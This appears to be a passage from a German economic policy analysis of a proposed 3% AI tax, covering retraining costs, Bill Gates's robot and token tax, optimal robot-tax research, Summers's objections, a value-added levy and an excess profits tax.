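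The best-known international review, *What Works?* (2018) by Card, Kluve and Weber (Andrea Weber, not the IAB economist), found more modest effects. It combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of programmes for the unemployed. Training raised employment by about 2 percentage points in the first year after a course and by almost 7 points later. Young people and older workers gained less than other groups, which is a problem for a programme that would have to help new entrants and office workers in their fifties. However, programmes worked better when the economy was weak, as Germany's has been.

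Dropouts add to the cost of retraining. Paul found in *Many Dropouts? Never Mind!* (2015) that about one in five participants in German training programmes for the unemployed left early. Some of them left for a job, so the money spent on their training was not necessarily wasted. But someone who leaves a heating course after a year has usually used public money and a year of working life without getting the certificate that employers want.

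Even successful retraining may leave a person worse off financially. Suppose the office worker would otherwise have found another job at her old pay after eight months. If she trains for two years instead, she is €800 a month worse off for 16 months, a loss of €12,800. The exam bonuses reduce this to €10,300. If her new occupation pays €100 a month more after tax than her old one, she needs about eight and a half years to recover the loss. If it pays less than her old one, she can recover the loss only if it protects her from losing her job again.

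### Trades and care as a destination

The Federal Statistical Office projected in 2024 that Germany could be short of 280,000 to 690,000 nurses by 2049. The Federal Employment Agency also lists electricians and heating engineers among the occupations where employers struggle to fill vacancies. IAB (2026) expected the supply of workers to fall by 40,000 in 2026, the first decline, although unemployment was rising by the same number.

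The general shortage has eased, though. The share of companies lacking skilled workers fell from 25.8% in October 2025 to 22.7%, the lowest in five years, according to an ifo survey reported in Spielwarenmesse's *Fachkräftemangel nimmt ab*. ifo attributes this partly to the weak economy and partly to AI. People who start a two-year course therefore can't be sure that their new occupation will be short of staff when they finish, though an ageing population makes care one of the safer choices.

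Whether retraining raises someone's pay depends on the job they leave. A qualified nurse in full-time work typically earns around €4,000 a month before tax, and an electrician or heating engineer about €3,500. That is more than most call-centre staff earn and similar to the pay of many office clerks. A bank clerk on €5,000 or a software developer on €6,000 would take a large pay cut. Care assistants, who need the shortest training, earn only about €3,000. The occupations DIW considers most exposed to AI are often the better-paid ones, so workers in them may have the least reason to accept retraining.

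The work is also harder on the body than office work. Nurses lift patients and work nights and weekends, and heating engineers carry boilers into cellars. A 30-year-old may cope well with this, but a 55-year-old with a bad back will not. Care workers already have some of the highest rates of sick leave in Germany. Nurses also need a state licence, and only they may legally perform certain tasks, such as planning a patient's care. A retrained electrician can be employed without a master craftsman's certificate but normally needs one to run her own firm.

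Many people who are already qualified to provide care have left the profession or work part-time. In 2022 the Chamber of Employees in Bremen and its partners surveyed about 12,700 of them for the study *Ich pflege wieder, wenn …* ("I'll go back into care if …"). The study cautiously estimates that better conditions could add the equivalent of 300,000 full-time nurses. People don't have to act on what they say in a survey, so the real number might be far lower. But even a tenth of that estimate would be equivalent to 30,000 full-time nurses who wouldn't need three years of training. Training an accountant to work on a ward also won't help much if people leave that ward because each shift has too few staff.

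For young people who can't find a first job, the nearest suitable apprenticeship may be in another town. IAB found that just over half of young people interested in an apprenticeship would not move for one or were unsure whether they would. A rent subsidy might help them more than another course.

In *Resilienz statt Reskilling*, Teutloff and Braesemann (2025) oppose any retraining for particular skills, arguing that nobody can predict which skills employers will want in five or ten years. Retraining accountants as financial advisers, for example, gains nothing if AI then replaces financial advisers too. They would rather teach general abilities, such as analytical thinking, and protect people's incomes while they change occupation. Their example is convincing for moves between office jobs, but it is less of a problem for Wildberger, who wants people to move into work that is very different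 from what AI does well.

However, AI could still affect care and the trades. In the scenario by Zika and colleagues, AI adds jobs in construction and in care homes and social work, but reduces them in health care, partly because it helps with diagnosis and administration. They don't consider the reduction necessarily bad, since hospitals are short of staff. Sondergeld makes a similar point about paperwork in care. If AI saved each nurse two hours of documentation in a 40-hour week, every 20 nurses would gain the equivalent of one extra full-time nurse without anyone being retrained.

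Some manual occupations are at greater risk from machines other than AI. *Beschäftigungseffekte der Digitalisierung und KI* (2025), from the Ludwigshafen institute IBE, cites estimates that existing technology could do almost 80% of bank clerks' tasks, 80% of industrial mechanics' tasks and 100% of the tasks of turners and milling machine operators. A retraining programme should therefore not treat all skilled manual work as equally safe. For example, installing a heat pump in an old house is much harder to automate than milling the same part repeatedly.

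### What 10,000 or 100,000 places would cost

For example, a single office worker who earned €3,500 a month before tax would receive about €1,450 a month in unemployment benefit, and the agency would pay around another €1,100 for her pension, health and care insurance. Over a two-year course, these payments add up to far more than the cost of the course itself.

| Item | Cost for 24 months |
|---|---|
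| Course fees | €20,000 |
| Benefit and social insurance, €2,550 a month | €61,200 |
| Supplement of €150 a month | €3,600 |
| Exam bonuses | €2,500 |
| Travel and childcare | €2,700 |
| Total | €90,000 |

Unemployment insurance could keep paying the benefit, as it does now, which would leave €28,800 per person for the AI tax to cover. A six-month course with living support would cost about €22,000, assuming €6,000 for fees and €700 for travel. The last column of the table below shows how many people could start each year with €76 million, the middle estimate of revenue from a 3% tax.

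| What the AI tax pays for | Per person | 10,000 people | 100,000 people | People funded by €76 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining and living support | €90,000 | €900 million | €9 billion | 840 |
| Full retraining, without the benefit | €28,800 | €288 million | €2.9 billion | 2,640 |
| Six-month course and living support | €22,000 | €220 million | €2.2 billion | 3,450 |

The tax would cover less than a tenth of the full cost of retraining 10,000 people a year, roughly the number derived from the 15-year scenario. Even the highest yield estimated earlier, €720 million from a 10% tax on a wide range of software, would pay for only 8,000. Retraining 100,000 people a year would cost more than twice what the agency now spends on all further training. Training places would also be a limit, since Germany's nursing schools take in only about 60,000 new trainees a year.

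If a fifth of participants dropped out halfway through, the cost per graduate would rise to about €101,000. But the state would have paid some of the benefit even without the course. Someone who would otherwise have been unemployed for eight months would have cost it about €20,000, so the additional cost of retraining her is closer to €70,000.

Training nurses could cost the fund less, because hospitals, care homes, the states and care insurance finance the training. Trainees pay no fees and usually earn about €1,400 a month or more before tax. An allowance of €800 a month, along the lines Weber suggests, might enable a former office worker with rent to pay to accept a place. It would cost €28,800 per trainee over three years, so the tax could support about 2,640 new trainees a year.

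Whether the state gets its money back depends mostly on how well the course works and how old the participant is. Suppose each additional year of employment brings the state €25,000 in taxes, contributions and saved benefits. If retraining raises the probability of having a job by 20 percentage points, the state gains an average of €5,000 a year and recovers €70,000 in 14 years. Someone who starts retraining at 40 would reach that point at 56, but someone who starts at 55 would retire first. The international review found a gain of almost 7 points, though it includes many shorter and cheaper courses. With that gain, recovering €70,000 would take about 42 years, longer than almost any participant has left to work.

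## Bill Gates's robot tax and the economics of taxing automation

Bill Gates wants companies that replace workers with machines to pay about as much tax on the machines' work as governments collected on the workers' wages. This would raise far more per job than a tax on AI sales, and it would slow automation by design. Wildberger has said he shares Gates's approach, although he wants German companies to adopt AI faster. Economists who have modelled robot taxes often find some case for one, but only at a rate of a few percent.

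### The 2017 interview

Gates proposed a robot tax in February 2017 in an interview with Quartz, an American business news site (*The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*). He gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year and pays income tax and social security tax on it. If a robot does the same job, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (quoted in Morris, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, 2017).

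Gates said in a passage reprinted by PJ Media (2017) that governments should raise the tax level "and even slow down the speed" of automation. He reasoned that machines might take over many kinds of work at about the same time, leaving people little time to move to other jobs.

The money would pay for work that people do better than machines and that society has too little of. Gates mentioned care for the elderly and work with children in schools. SiliconANGLE's *Robots should be taxed when they eliminate jobs, says Bill Gates* (2017) adds the sick and children with special needs to the groups who would be helped. Gates wanted governments to run these programmes because he didn't expect businesses to direct the jobs towards people with low incomes.

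Gates was vague about who would pay. He told Quartz that part of the money could come from the profits companies make by saving labour, and part from some kind of tax on robots, which he didn't think would outrage robot makers.

### What Gates added in 2026

Gates returned to the idea in a long essay in August 2026, covered in Pringle (2026), *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. He wrote that an employer pays payroll taxes on an employee's earnings but can usually write off a robot immediately, so "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

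Companies also deduct wages from their taxable profit, in the same year they pay them, so the argument about write-offs is weaker than it sounds. The machine is cheaper because nobody owes wage tax or social contributions on its work.

Gates now wanted to tax AI tokens as well as robots. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the token tax would make replacing people more expensive and provide money for those who lose work. He wanted to spare uses of AI that make medicine and education cheaper, and to spend the revenue on retraining and a stronger safety net. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he called his proposed tax change "greater than any in my lifetime". He also wanted the law to reserve some jobs for people.

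In September, Gates returned to his original principle. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that governments could define a unit of labour and tax it similarly whether a person or a machine performs it, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026).

A robot tax is harder to define than Gates's factory example suggests. A chatbot that proofreads every email in a company does work that would have taken people many hours, but nobody would have hired them to do it. If the tax applies only when a company replaces workers, a new competitor that never hired anyone pays nothing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), an overview, notes that sceptics have long considered robot taxes difficult to define, administer and justify.

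By November, Gates was also backing a tax on billionaires (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*). It would tax the owners of successful AI companies but would not affect an employer's choice between hiring a person and using a machine.

### Gates and Wildberger compared

heise online wrote that Wildberger had "similar ideas" to Gates. They do share a concern for displaced workers, but they would tax different things.

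| | Gates | Wildberger, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object taxed | Work that machines take over from people, and AI tokens since 2026 | Turnover made with AI |
| Payer | Mainly the company that replaces workers | Probably the seller of AI |
| Purpose | Slow automation and replace lost wage taxes | Make those who profit from AI share the cost of change |
| Effect on adoption | Slower, as intended | Slower only if sellers raise prices, which he does not want |
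| Use of the money | Jobs in care and schools, and since 2026 retraining and the safety net | Retraining, for example for care and the skilled trades |

Gates and Wildberger both want more people to work in care. In 2017 Gates wanted to fund care jobs, whereas Wildberger would fund training courses for them. Gates's version would do more for an understaffed ward. But a nurse earning €4,000 a month costs an employer about €58,000 a year, so the €76 million from a 3% AI tax would pay for only about 1,300 nurses.

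The difference in who pays matters more. Suppose a mail-order company replaces ten customer-service employees with a chatbot that costs €100,000 a year. Each employee earned €3,500 a month before tax and took home €2,400, like the office worker in the retraining example. The employer also paid about €740 a month in social contributions. Each job therefore brought the state and the social insurance funds around €1,840 a month, or €22,000 a year.

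Under Gates's principle, the mail-order company would owe about €220,000 a year for the ten jobs, while under a 3% AI revenue tax the chatbot's seller would owe €3,000 a year. Fully retraining one person costs €90,000. Gates's tax on a single job would raise that amount in about four years, compared with 30 years for the AI revenue tax on the whole chatbot contract.

Even Gates's tax might not save the jobs. The ten employees cost the company about €510,000 a year, so the chatbot saves it €410,000 without the tax and €190,000 with it. With the tax, the company would keep its staff only if the chatbot cost more than about €290,000 a year, which is roughly what the ten employees take home. A tax like this would mostly stop automation that saves companies little, not the most profitable job cuts.

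Wildberger doesn't want to stop automation. In a speech to the Bundestag, published by the federal government, he described a Munich founder whose AI makes production up to 20% more efficient. Her first customer was in the United States, where the rules made it easier to start using the product. "That must not happen to us," he said. His ministry's website quotes him calling AI a great growth engine, "but only for those who build it, not just buy it".

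Of Gates's two proposals, the token tax is closer to Wildberger's idea than the robot tax is, because the AI company could pay it as a percentage of its sales. But if the tax led German companies to buy less AI, Gates would consider that part of its purpose, while Wildberger would consider it harmful.

### Why economists usually oppose taxes on machines

Economists normally advise against taxing what companies use to produce other things. Suppose a machine builder can check a batch of parts with a camera system for €100 or with people for €104, so it uses the camera. If a 5% tax raises the cost of the camera to €105, the company switches to people. The check then costs €4 more than before, and the state collects nothing from the tax. A tax on finished goods avoids this problem because customers pay it whichever method the company uses, so the company still chooses the cheaper one.

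Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this point in 1971. According to their production efficiency theorem, a government should tax what people earn and buy, and leave companies' purchases from each other untaxed. This holds even when the taxes on people discourage work or spending. VAT follows the same logic by letting most businesses reclaim the tax they pay on purchases. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI that companies use in production for the same reason.

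The camera example assumes that €104 is the true cost of the work. But at the rates in the mail-order example, about €45 of that goes to taxes and contributions, and the inspectors keep €59. If they find other work at the same pay, €104 is the true cost, because another employer gets work worth that much. If they stay unemployed, the company has spent €100 on a camera to avoid work that people would have done for €59. Whether a tax on machines is wasteful therefore depends a good deal on how easily the replaced workers find new jobs.

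Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated this tax advantage for the United States in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, taxing labour less and capital more would raise employment by about 4%. They recommend a tax on automation only if the government can't make this larger change.

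Their figures support Gates's complaint more than they support his robot tax. A government that finds labor too expensive compared with machines can lower taxes on labor, which doesn't require defining a robot.

The gap is probably at least as wide in Germany, where taxes and contributions take 43% of what the office worker costs her employer. Companies there can also write off machines quickly, deducting up to 30% of a machine's remaining value each year if they buy it between July 2025 and the end of 2027. But part of the contributions pays for the worker's own pension, which a machine doesn't need. Charging a machine the full amount, as Gates suggests, would therefore more than cancel its tax advantage.

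### When unequal wages justify a tax

The production efficiency theorem assumes that the government can tax every kind of work at its own rate. In practice, a tax office sees how much people earn but doesn't set a separate rate for each occupation, so the theorem's conclusion may not always hold.

Suppose a clerk earns €20 an hour, or €800 for a 40-hour week, and an engineer earns €40 an hour. The government pays a supplement to everyone who earns €800 a week. The engineer can work 20 hours, earn €800 and collect the supplement too, so a generous supplement is expensive. A tax on robots raises demand for clerks, whom robots replace, and lowers demand for engineers, who work with robots. If the clerk's wage rises to €21 and the engineer's falls to €38, the clerk earns €840 a week, and the engineer has to work about 22 hours to match that. Cutting her hours is then less attractive, so the government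 can give the clerk more generous support. It has to weigh this benefit against the output lost because of the tax.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro calculated the best tax on robots in a model based on the American economy. In the model, workers choose between routine and non-routine work before their first job and can't switch later. Robots, which get cheaper over time, replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. In the 2020 version of the paper, the best tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs in the past have retired. They estimate that the American tax system taxed robots at 1.8% after the 2017 reform.

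The government in this model treats later generations less generously to give young people a reason to learn non-routine work. It has to announce this plan and keep to it, which would be hard because in every later decade it would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of that time.

The model's assumption that workers can't change occupation matters most for Wildberger's plan. The tax helps people who can't retrain, so the better retraining works, the weaker the case for the tax. This would favor a temporary tax that pays for courses until fewer people need them. But the studies of retraining suggest that a 55-year-old office worker may be nearly as unable to change occupation as the workers in the model.

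Rebelo and colleagues also reject Gates's original reason for a robot tax. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so the government doesn't need to replace lost wage taxes. This result is less reassuring for Germany than for the United States. In the model, workers keep their jobs at lower wages and the country that automates keeps the gains, but Germany would lose part of those gains to AI sellers abroad.

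Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, made fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. They assumed competitive markets and an income tax that is the same for every occupation. Their formula compares how much robots change wages at different income levels with how much companies spend on robots. They used evidence from the United States between 1990 and 2007, when one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. The best tax was between 3.78% and 6.42% in their April 2022 draft, and between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value in the published version, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*.

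A change that large between two versions of the same paper shows how sensitive such figures are, though every version points to a small tax. Costinot and Werning also find that the best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot has less effect on wages. Germany couldn't yet use their formula for AI with much confidence, since studies there have so far found more about hiring than about wages.

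Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, is even more doubtful. In his model, a government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheaper. But it can achieve most of the benefit by changing the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. His earlier version, Thuemmel (2018), instead recommended a small tax that became negligible as robots got cheaper, and the gain was tiny there too. He advised against a robot tax in the Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?* (2019).

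The rates in these models are far below what Gates has in mind. A one-time tax of 3.7% on a €100,000 robot comes to €3,700. In the American data, each robot in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. If these were German workers earning €3,500 a month, taxing the robot at a level similar to theirs would cost the company about €73,000 a year. Werning told MIT's news office that supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

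A 3% tax on AI sales would fall within the range these models support for robots. This is partly a coincidence, because those rates are based on the tax's effect on wages, not the revenue it raises.

### Robots and AI affect different workers

The argument for taxing robots to reduce wage inequality applies to AI only if AI hurts people who already earn less. Industrial robots mostly replaced routine workers, but the occupations most exposed to AI in Germany include well-paid ones such as software development. A tax on AI would support programmers' wages more than carers' wages. Under the robot models, a government that wants more equal pay might then have a reason to encourage AI rather than tax it.

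*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) examines this case. It starts from evidence that AI, unlike earlier automation, seems to reduce wage inequality. In its model, taxing AI becomes the best policy once cognitive workers, such as office staff, begin to consider switching to manual jobs. According to the paper, this could happen soon because AI is improving so quickly.

In the model, the tax probably discourages people from leaving cognitive work, because it makes AI more expensive and cognitive work better paid. Wildberger wants office workers to move into care and the trades, so his tax would work against his own retraining courses. At 3%, though, the courses would surely have the larger effect on anyone who got a place.

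Call-centre staff and young people without experience often earn little and could lose work to AI, so the original argument for a robot tax fits them better than it fits senior programmers. A tax on all AI sales can't distinguish between the two groups.

### Summers's objections and the replies

Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, criticised Gates's proposal in the *Washington Post* in March 2017. He called it "protectionism against progress" and asked why a government should single out robots. He argued that airport check-in machines, word-processing programs and mobile banking also save labour, and that vaccines reduce doctors' work.

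Gates's later idea of taxing any unit of labour partly answers the objection, because it would treat all these machines alike, but it makes the tax much harder to administer. Wildberger can avoid the objection more easily if he presents his tax as a contribution from a very profitable industry. He would then have to explain why other profitable industries don't pay one.

Summers also argued that innovation should be subsidised because inventors receive only a small part of the benefit from what they invent. Gates replies that his critics overlook the value that work has for people beyond their pay. With so much innovation on the way, he wrote in August, "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. Both arguments rely on benefits that market prices leave out, and nobody has measured these benefits well enough to say which is larger. German employers already struggle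 to find nurses and electricians, and keeping people in jobs that software could do leaves fewer workers available for those occupations.

Summers's most important objection is that a robot tax could reduce output. Suppose 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them from building the robots, and society would lose the additional output. Summers would rather allow the robots and use taxes and benefits to compensate people who lose their jobs.

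Supporters of a small robot tax reply that such compensation also has a drawback, because taxes on income discourage work. Rebelo and colleagues calculate this trade-off. But their argument is weaker for people who lose their jobs than for people whose wages fall, because the Federal Employment Agency knows who is unemployed and can offer them a course without having to guess from their income what kind of work they do. A programme like Wildberger's is thus close to what Summers recommends, and its funding doesn't have to come from a tax on AI.

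Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, warned in 2017 that a robot tax could also harm workers. Where robots and people work together, fewer robots mean less hiring and slower wage growth. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejected Gates's plan soon after the August essay, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia would lose sales if customers used less AI.

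Weber objects on more practical grounds that robot taxes already exist in the form of taxes on profit. Germany taxes the income from work, not work itself, and it taxes the income from robots in the same way. He argues that a direct tax on using robots would hinder technical progress unnecessarily. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) also opposes a tax on using AI, though it accepts that governments may need to rethink taxes on profits, capital gains or consumption.

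Profit taxes offset at least part of the revenue lost when the mail-order company replaces ten employees. Its profit rises by €410,000 a year, on which it owes about €123,000 in tax. The state and the social insurance funds lose about €220,000 in taxes and contributions on the wages. If none of the ten finds another job, the public budget is almost €100,000 a year worse off, before unemployment benefits. If five find work at the same pay, it is slightly better off.

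Three things could spoil this result. Competition may force the company to pass its savings on to customers, which leaves less profit to tax. The chatbot's price may rise until most of the gain goes to the seller abroad. Even if total revenue holds up, social insurance loses money, because about four fifths of what the public budget loses on the wages are social contributions, while profit taxes go to the federal government, the states and the municipalities.

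### What the European Parliament rejected and South Korea introduced

The European Parliament voted on a resolution about legal rules for robots on 16 February 2017, the day before Quartz published its interview with Gates, although people often cite the vote as a rejection of his robot tax. A draft by Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, had suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social contributions. PJ Media's extract describes the idea as a tax on robot owners to fund training for workers who lose their jobs.

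Parliament adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123 but left out the tax (Stan, 2026, *How Bill Gates uses AI, and why he thinks nobody is preparing*). It could not have introduced one anyway, because it has only an advisory role in EU tax law. The reporting duty would also have had the same problem as a tax on the turnover of companies that use AI.

Also in 2017, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation equipment. The change is often called the world's first robot tax, although it introduced no new tax. Companies could subtract part of the equipment's cost from their tax bill, and the government cut that share by up to two percentage points. A large company that bought equipment for €100,000 could then subtract €1,000 instead of €3,000.

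For the company, losing €2,000 of tax relief is much the same as paying a 2% tax, which is within Costinot and Werning's range. The method is also easier to administer, because a company that wants the tax break has to prove that its purchase qualifies. Germany could do something similar by excluding robots from its fast write-off for machines. That wouldn't apply to the mail-order company's chatbot, because the company rents it by the month and has nothing to write off over several years.

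### If machines did most of the work

In the robot models, people still earn most of their income from work. Some newer research examines how a government could fund itself if they did not. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider AI that can do virtually all economically valuable work, and divide the transition into two stages.

In the first, machines replace human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue. Unlike taxes on machines, they don't discourage investment if the rate stays constant. Someone with €1,000 can spend it now or invest it and spend the proceeds in ten years, and the tax takes the same share either way. A tax on the investment's returns would make waiting less worthwhile.

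In the second stage, AI systems would run themselves and use a growing share of output to build more AI systems. Human consumption would be too small a share of the economy for taxes on it to fund the state, so governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting. Just as a fishing fleet that catches too much this year leaves fewer fish to breed, a government that taxes a growing AI economy heavily collects less from it later. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income in the future.

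Germany's employment figures show that it is still far from either stage. For the next few decades, the consumption tax is the more relevant part of the theory, and Germany already has one in VAT.

However, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from poorer people, who spend more of what they earn. This matters more if most income goes to people who own machines and shares. A government could return part of the money to every household as a fixed payment, which would favour the poor, but it would then have less to replace lost wage taxes. In Germany, a higher VAT would also affect pensioners, who no longer pay contributions to unemployment insurance. The additional revenue would reach the social insurance funds only if parliament transferred it.

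## Other ways to replace lost taxes on wages

About half of Germany's public revenue depends on wages. If total wages fell by 1%, the state and the social insurance funds would lose about €8 billion a year, roughly a hundred times what a 3% AI tax would raise. Higher VAT could fill such a gap most easily. A levy on companies' value added would bring money directly to social insurance, but it would raise little from AI sellers abroad.

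### How much revenue depends on wages

Social contributions come to about 42% of gross pay in 2026, as Cornelißen notes, and employer and employee each pay about half. They fund pensions, health care, long-term care and unemployment benefit. For the office worker on €3,500 a month, they amount to about €1,470, and she also pays around €370 in wage tax. If software takes over her job and she doesn't find another, all of this revenue disappears.

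In 2024 the social insurance funds took in €649.4 billion in contributions, and wage tax raised €248.9 billion, according to Sozialpolitik-aktuell's *Finanzierung des Sozialstaates, Eckdaten 2024*. Together these made up 56% of all taxes and contributions. Pensioners, other benefit recipients and self-employed people paid roughly €93 billion of the contributions, so the share that depends on wages is about 50%.

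Germany relies on social security contributions more than most rich countries do. They provide about 41% of its revenue from taxes and contributions, while the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* puts the average among member countries at 25.5% in 2023.

The revenue is still large compared with what the state could plausibly lose from AI eliminating jobs. In the 15-year scenario from the retraining section, AI eliminates 790,000 jobs and creates about as many others. If no new jobs appeared, and each lost job had brought in €22,000 a year like the office worker's, the state would lose about €17 billion a year, or 1% of public revenue.

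Social insurance would lose the most revenue, as in the example of the mail-order company. The Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business association close to Wildberger's party, points out in *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit in Deutschland* (2026) that higher receipts from other taxes don't automatically replace contributions. In 2024, contributions provided €305.9 billion of the pension insurance's €402 billion income.

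If the wage bill fell by 5% and spending stayed the same, the contribution rate would have to rise from 42% to about 44%. Staff would then cost more relative to software, giving employers another reason to automate. The Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2026) already forecasts a significant rise in contribution rates, regardless of AI's effects. The pension insurance would at least save some money later, because people who pay in less earn smaller pensions.

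A company with sites in several municipalities divides its trade tax among them according to the wages it pays in each, so a data centre with few staff brings its host town very little. Cornelißen reports that the coalition agreed in July to change this for data centres. The change would give those towns a larger share without raising more tax overall.

### The value-added levy

A value-added levy (*Wertschöpfungsabgabe*) would charge employers' social contributions on wages and profits together. Suppose two firms each add €10 million of value a year. One pays €8 million in wages and makes €2 million in profit, and the other does the reverse. Employers now pay about 21% of wages in contributions, so a levy of 10.5% on value added would raise the same total from the two firms.

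| | Firm with high wages | Firm with high profit | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | €8 million | €2 million | €10 million |
| Profit before contributions | €2 million | €8 million | €10 million |
| Contributions at 21% of wages | €1.68 million | €0.42 million | €2.10 million |
| Levy at 10.5% of value added | €1.05 million | €1.05 million | €2.10 million |
| Profit left under contributions | €0.32 million | €7.58 million | €7.90 million |
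| Profit left under the levy | €0.95 million | €6.95 million | €7.90 million |

The levy would almost triple the remaining profit of the firm with high wages and reduce the other firm's profit by about 8%. Across the German economy, wages subject to contributions make up a little under half of value added, so replacing all employers' contributions would require a levy rate of roughly 9% to 10%.

The value-added levy differs from value added tax (VAT), which is in effect a tax on consumption because companies reclaim it on the machines they buy and don't charge it on exports. A carmaker would owe the levy on its wages and profits even if it exported every car.

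The mail-order company that replaced ten employees with a chatbot no longer pays €420,000 in gross wages, but pays €100,000 for the chatbot. Today it also saves almost €89,000 a year in employer contributions. Under a 10.5% levy it would save only €10,500, because most of the former wages would become profit, which the levy also covers. The company would still be about €330,000 a year better off with the chatbot, so the levy would protect revenue much better than jobs. The social insurance funds would still lose the €89,000 that the ten employees paid themselves.

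The mail-order company saves €10,500 because the €100,000 it now pays the chatbot's seller is a bought-in cost and no longer counts as its own value added. Cornelißen, who proposes a levy of this kind, argues that it would reach small firms' automation indirectly because software companies, model developers and data centres would pay it. This is true of those in Germany, but an American developer with a small office in Munich adds hardly any value in Germany and so would pay hardly anything.

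Under Cornelißen's version, the levy's rate would rise with the ratio of profit to staff costs, and companies could deduct what they spend on retraining. Small firms would be exempt based on their turnover or value added instead of their number of employees, because otherwise a law firm that cut its staff from 60 to 20 could escape the levy by automating. Since the levy would depend on a company's present ratio rather than on recent job cuts, a start-up that never hired many people would pay too, which solves a problem Gates's robot tax has with new competitors. But a high ratio doesn't prove that a company has automated, since one that earns its money from an old drug patent also makes a lot of profit with few staff.

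### Why Germany and Austria never introduced it

Social Democrats and trade unionists in Germany promoted the levy from the late 1970s, when people worried about industrial robots and microelectronics. Herbert Ehrenberg, the SPD labour minister until 1982, supported it. In Austria, the social affairs minister Alfred Dallinger campaigned for it in the 1980s. Opponents in both countries called it a machine tax. Austria's chancellor Christian Kern revived the proposal in 2016, but his conservative coalition partner rejected it.

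Employers' associations and pro-business parties opposed the levy mainly because it would make investment less profitable. Suppose a new production line earns €1 million a year in profit. After profit tax of about 30%, the company keeps €700,000. With a 10.5% levy that it can deduct from taxable profit, it keeps €626,500. Chemical plants and power companies would pay more, while shops and cleaning firms would pay less. The industries that would pay more were also among the biggest investors.

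Other objections were practical. An employer knows its wage bill every month but its profit only after the end of the year, and profits are easier to move abroad than staff. Value added is also hard to measure in banks and has little meaning for a town hall, which makes no profit.

The levy would also weaken the link between contributions and benefits. Employees who earn more pay more into the pension insurance and later get a higher pension, but a levy on profit would not entitle anyone to a pension, so social insurance would look more like ordinary tax funding. Supporters can fairly reply that the state already funds social spending from taxes on a large scale, with €464.8 billion in 2024.

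Italy introduced a similar levy in 1998, when it replaced employers' health contributions and several other charges with IRAP, a regional tax on companies' value added. The EU's highest court ruled in 2006 that IRAP was not a forbidden second VAT, which would help Germany defend a similar levy. But companies complained that they owed tax on their payroll even when they made a loss, and since 2015 they have been able to deduct the cost of permanent staff. This has made IRAP much closer to a tax on profit and interest.

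Germany could start on a smaller scale. MLP's *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026), an article from a German financial services company, favours a cautious widening of the contribution base that raises no additional revenue. Cutting contributions by one percentage point of wages, for example, would cost about €13 billion a year, which a levy of just under 0.5% of value added would replace. Such a low rate would hardly deter investment, but it would also do little to make staff cheaper.

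### The SPD's plan for a broader base

The SPD's parliamentary group adopted a position paper on work and AI on 4 September 2026 (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Für zukunftsfeste Arbeit und ein krisenfestes Land*, 2026). In the passage Cornelißen quotes, the group warns that wage tax revenue may fall as machines take over more tasks. It therefore wants all working people, and further sources of income and value added, to gradually contribute more to the welfare state.

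The draft also mentioned profits from AI-driven productivity, a possible "AI dividend" and a larger contribution from capital income, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *SPD-Fraktion diskutiert Übergewinnsteuer auf KI-Konzerne*. The draft gave no rates, and Cornelißen notes that the adopted paper also leaves open which instrument to use and what to tax. The adopted paper is about as vague as Wildberger, but describes the fiscal problem more clearly than he did. Oddly, it names the wage tax as the revenue at risk, even though contributions bring in 2.6 times as much.

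Including all working people in the public pension insurance would mainly add civil servants and the self-employed, many of whom don't pay into it now. This change is easy to define and would bring in money immediately. But the new contributors would later draw pensions, and the state would probably have to pay an employer's share for its civil servants. The change also wouldn't make the system less dependent on work. A freelance translator who loses her customers to AI would pay less, just as an employee who loses her job to AI would.

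### Excess profits and profit shifting

An excess profits tax falls only on profit above a level that the law treats as normal. Germany used one for 2022 and 2023, when it charged oil, gas and coal companies 33% of any profit above 120% of their 2018 to 2021 average. A company with an average profit of €100 million that made €140 million would have paid 33% of €20 million, or €6.6 million.

Matthias Miersch, who leads the SPD parliamentary group, said in September that the group would discuss such a tax for AI companies whose profits passed a threshold. The energy rule would not suit AI companies, because a company that used to make losses has no normal past profit to compare with. The law would have to set a normal profit margin or return on capital instead.

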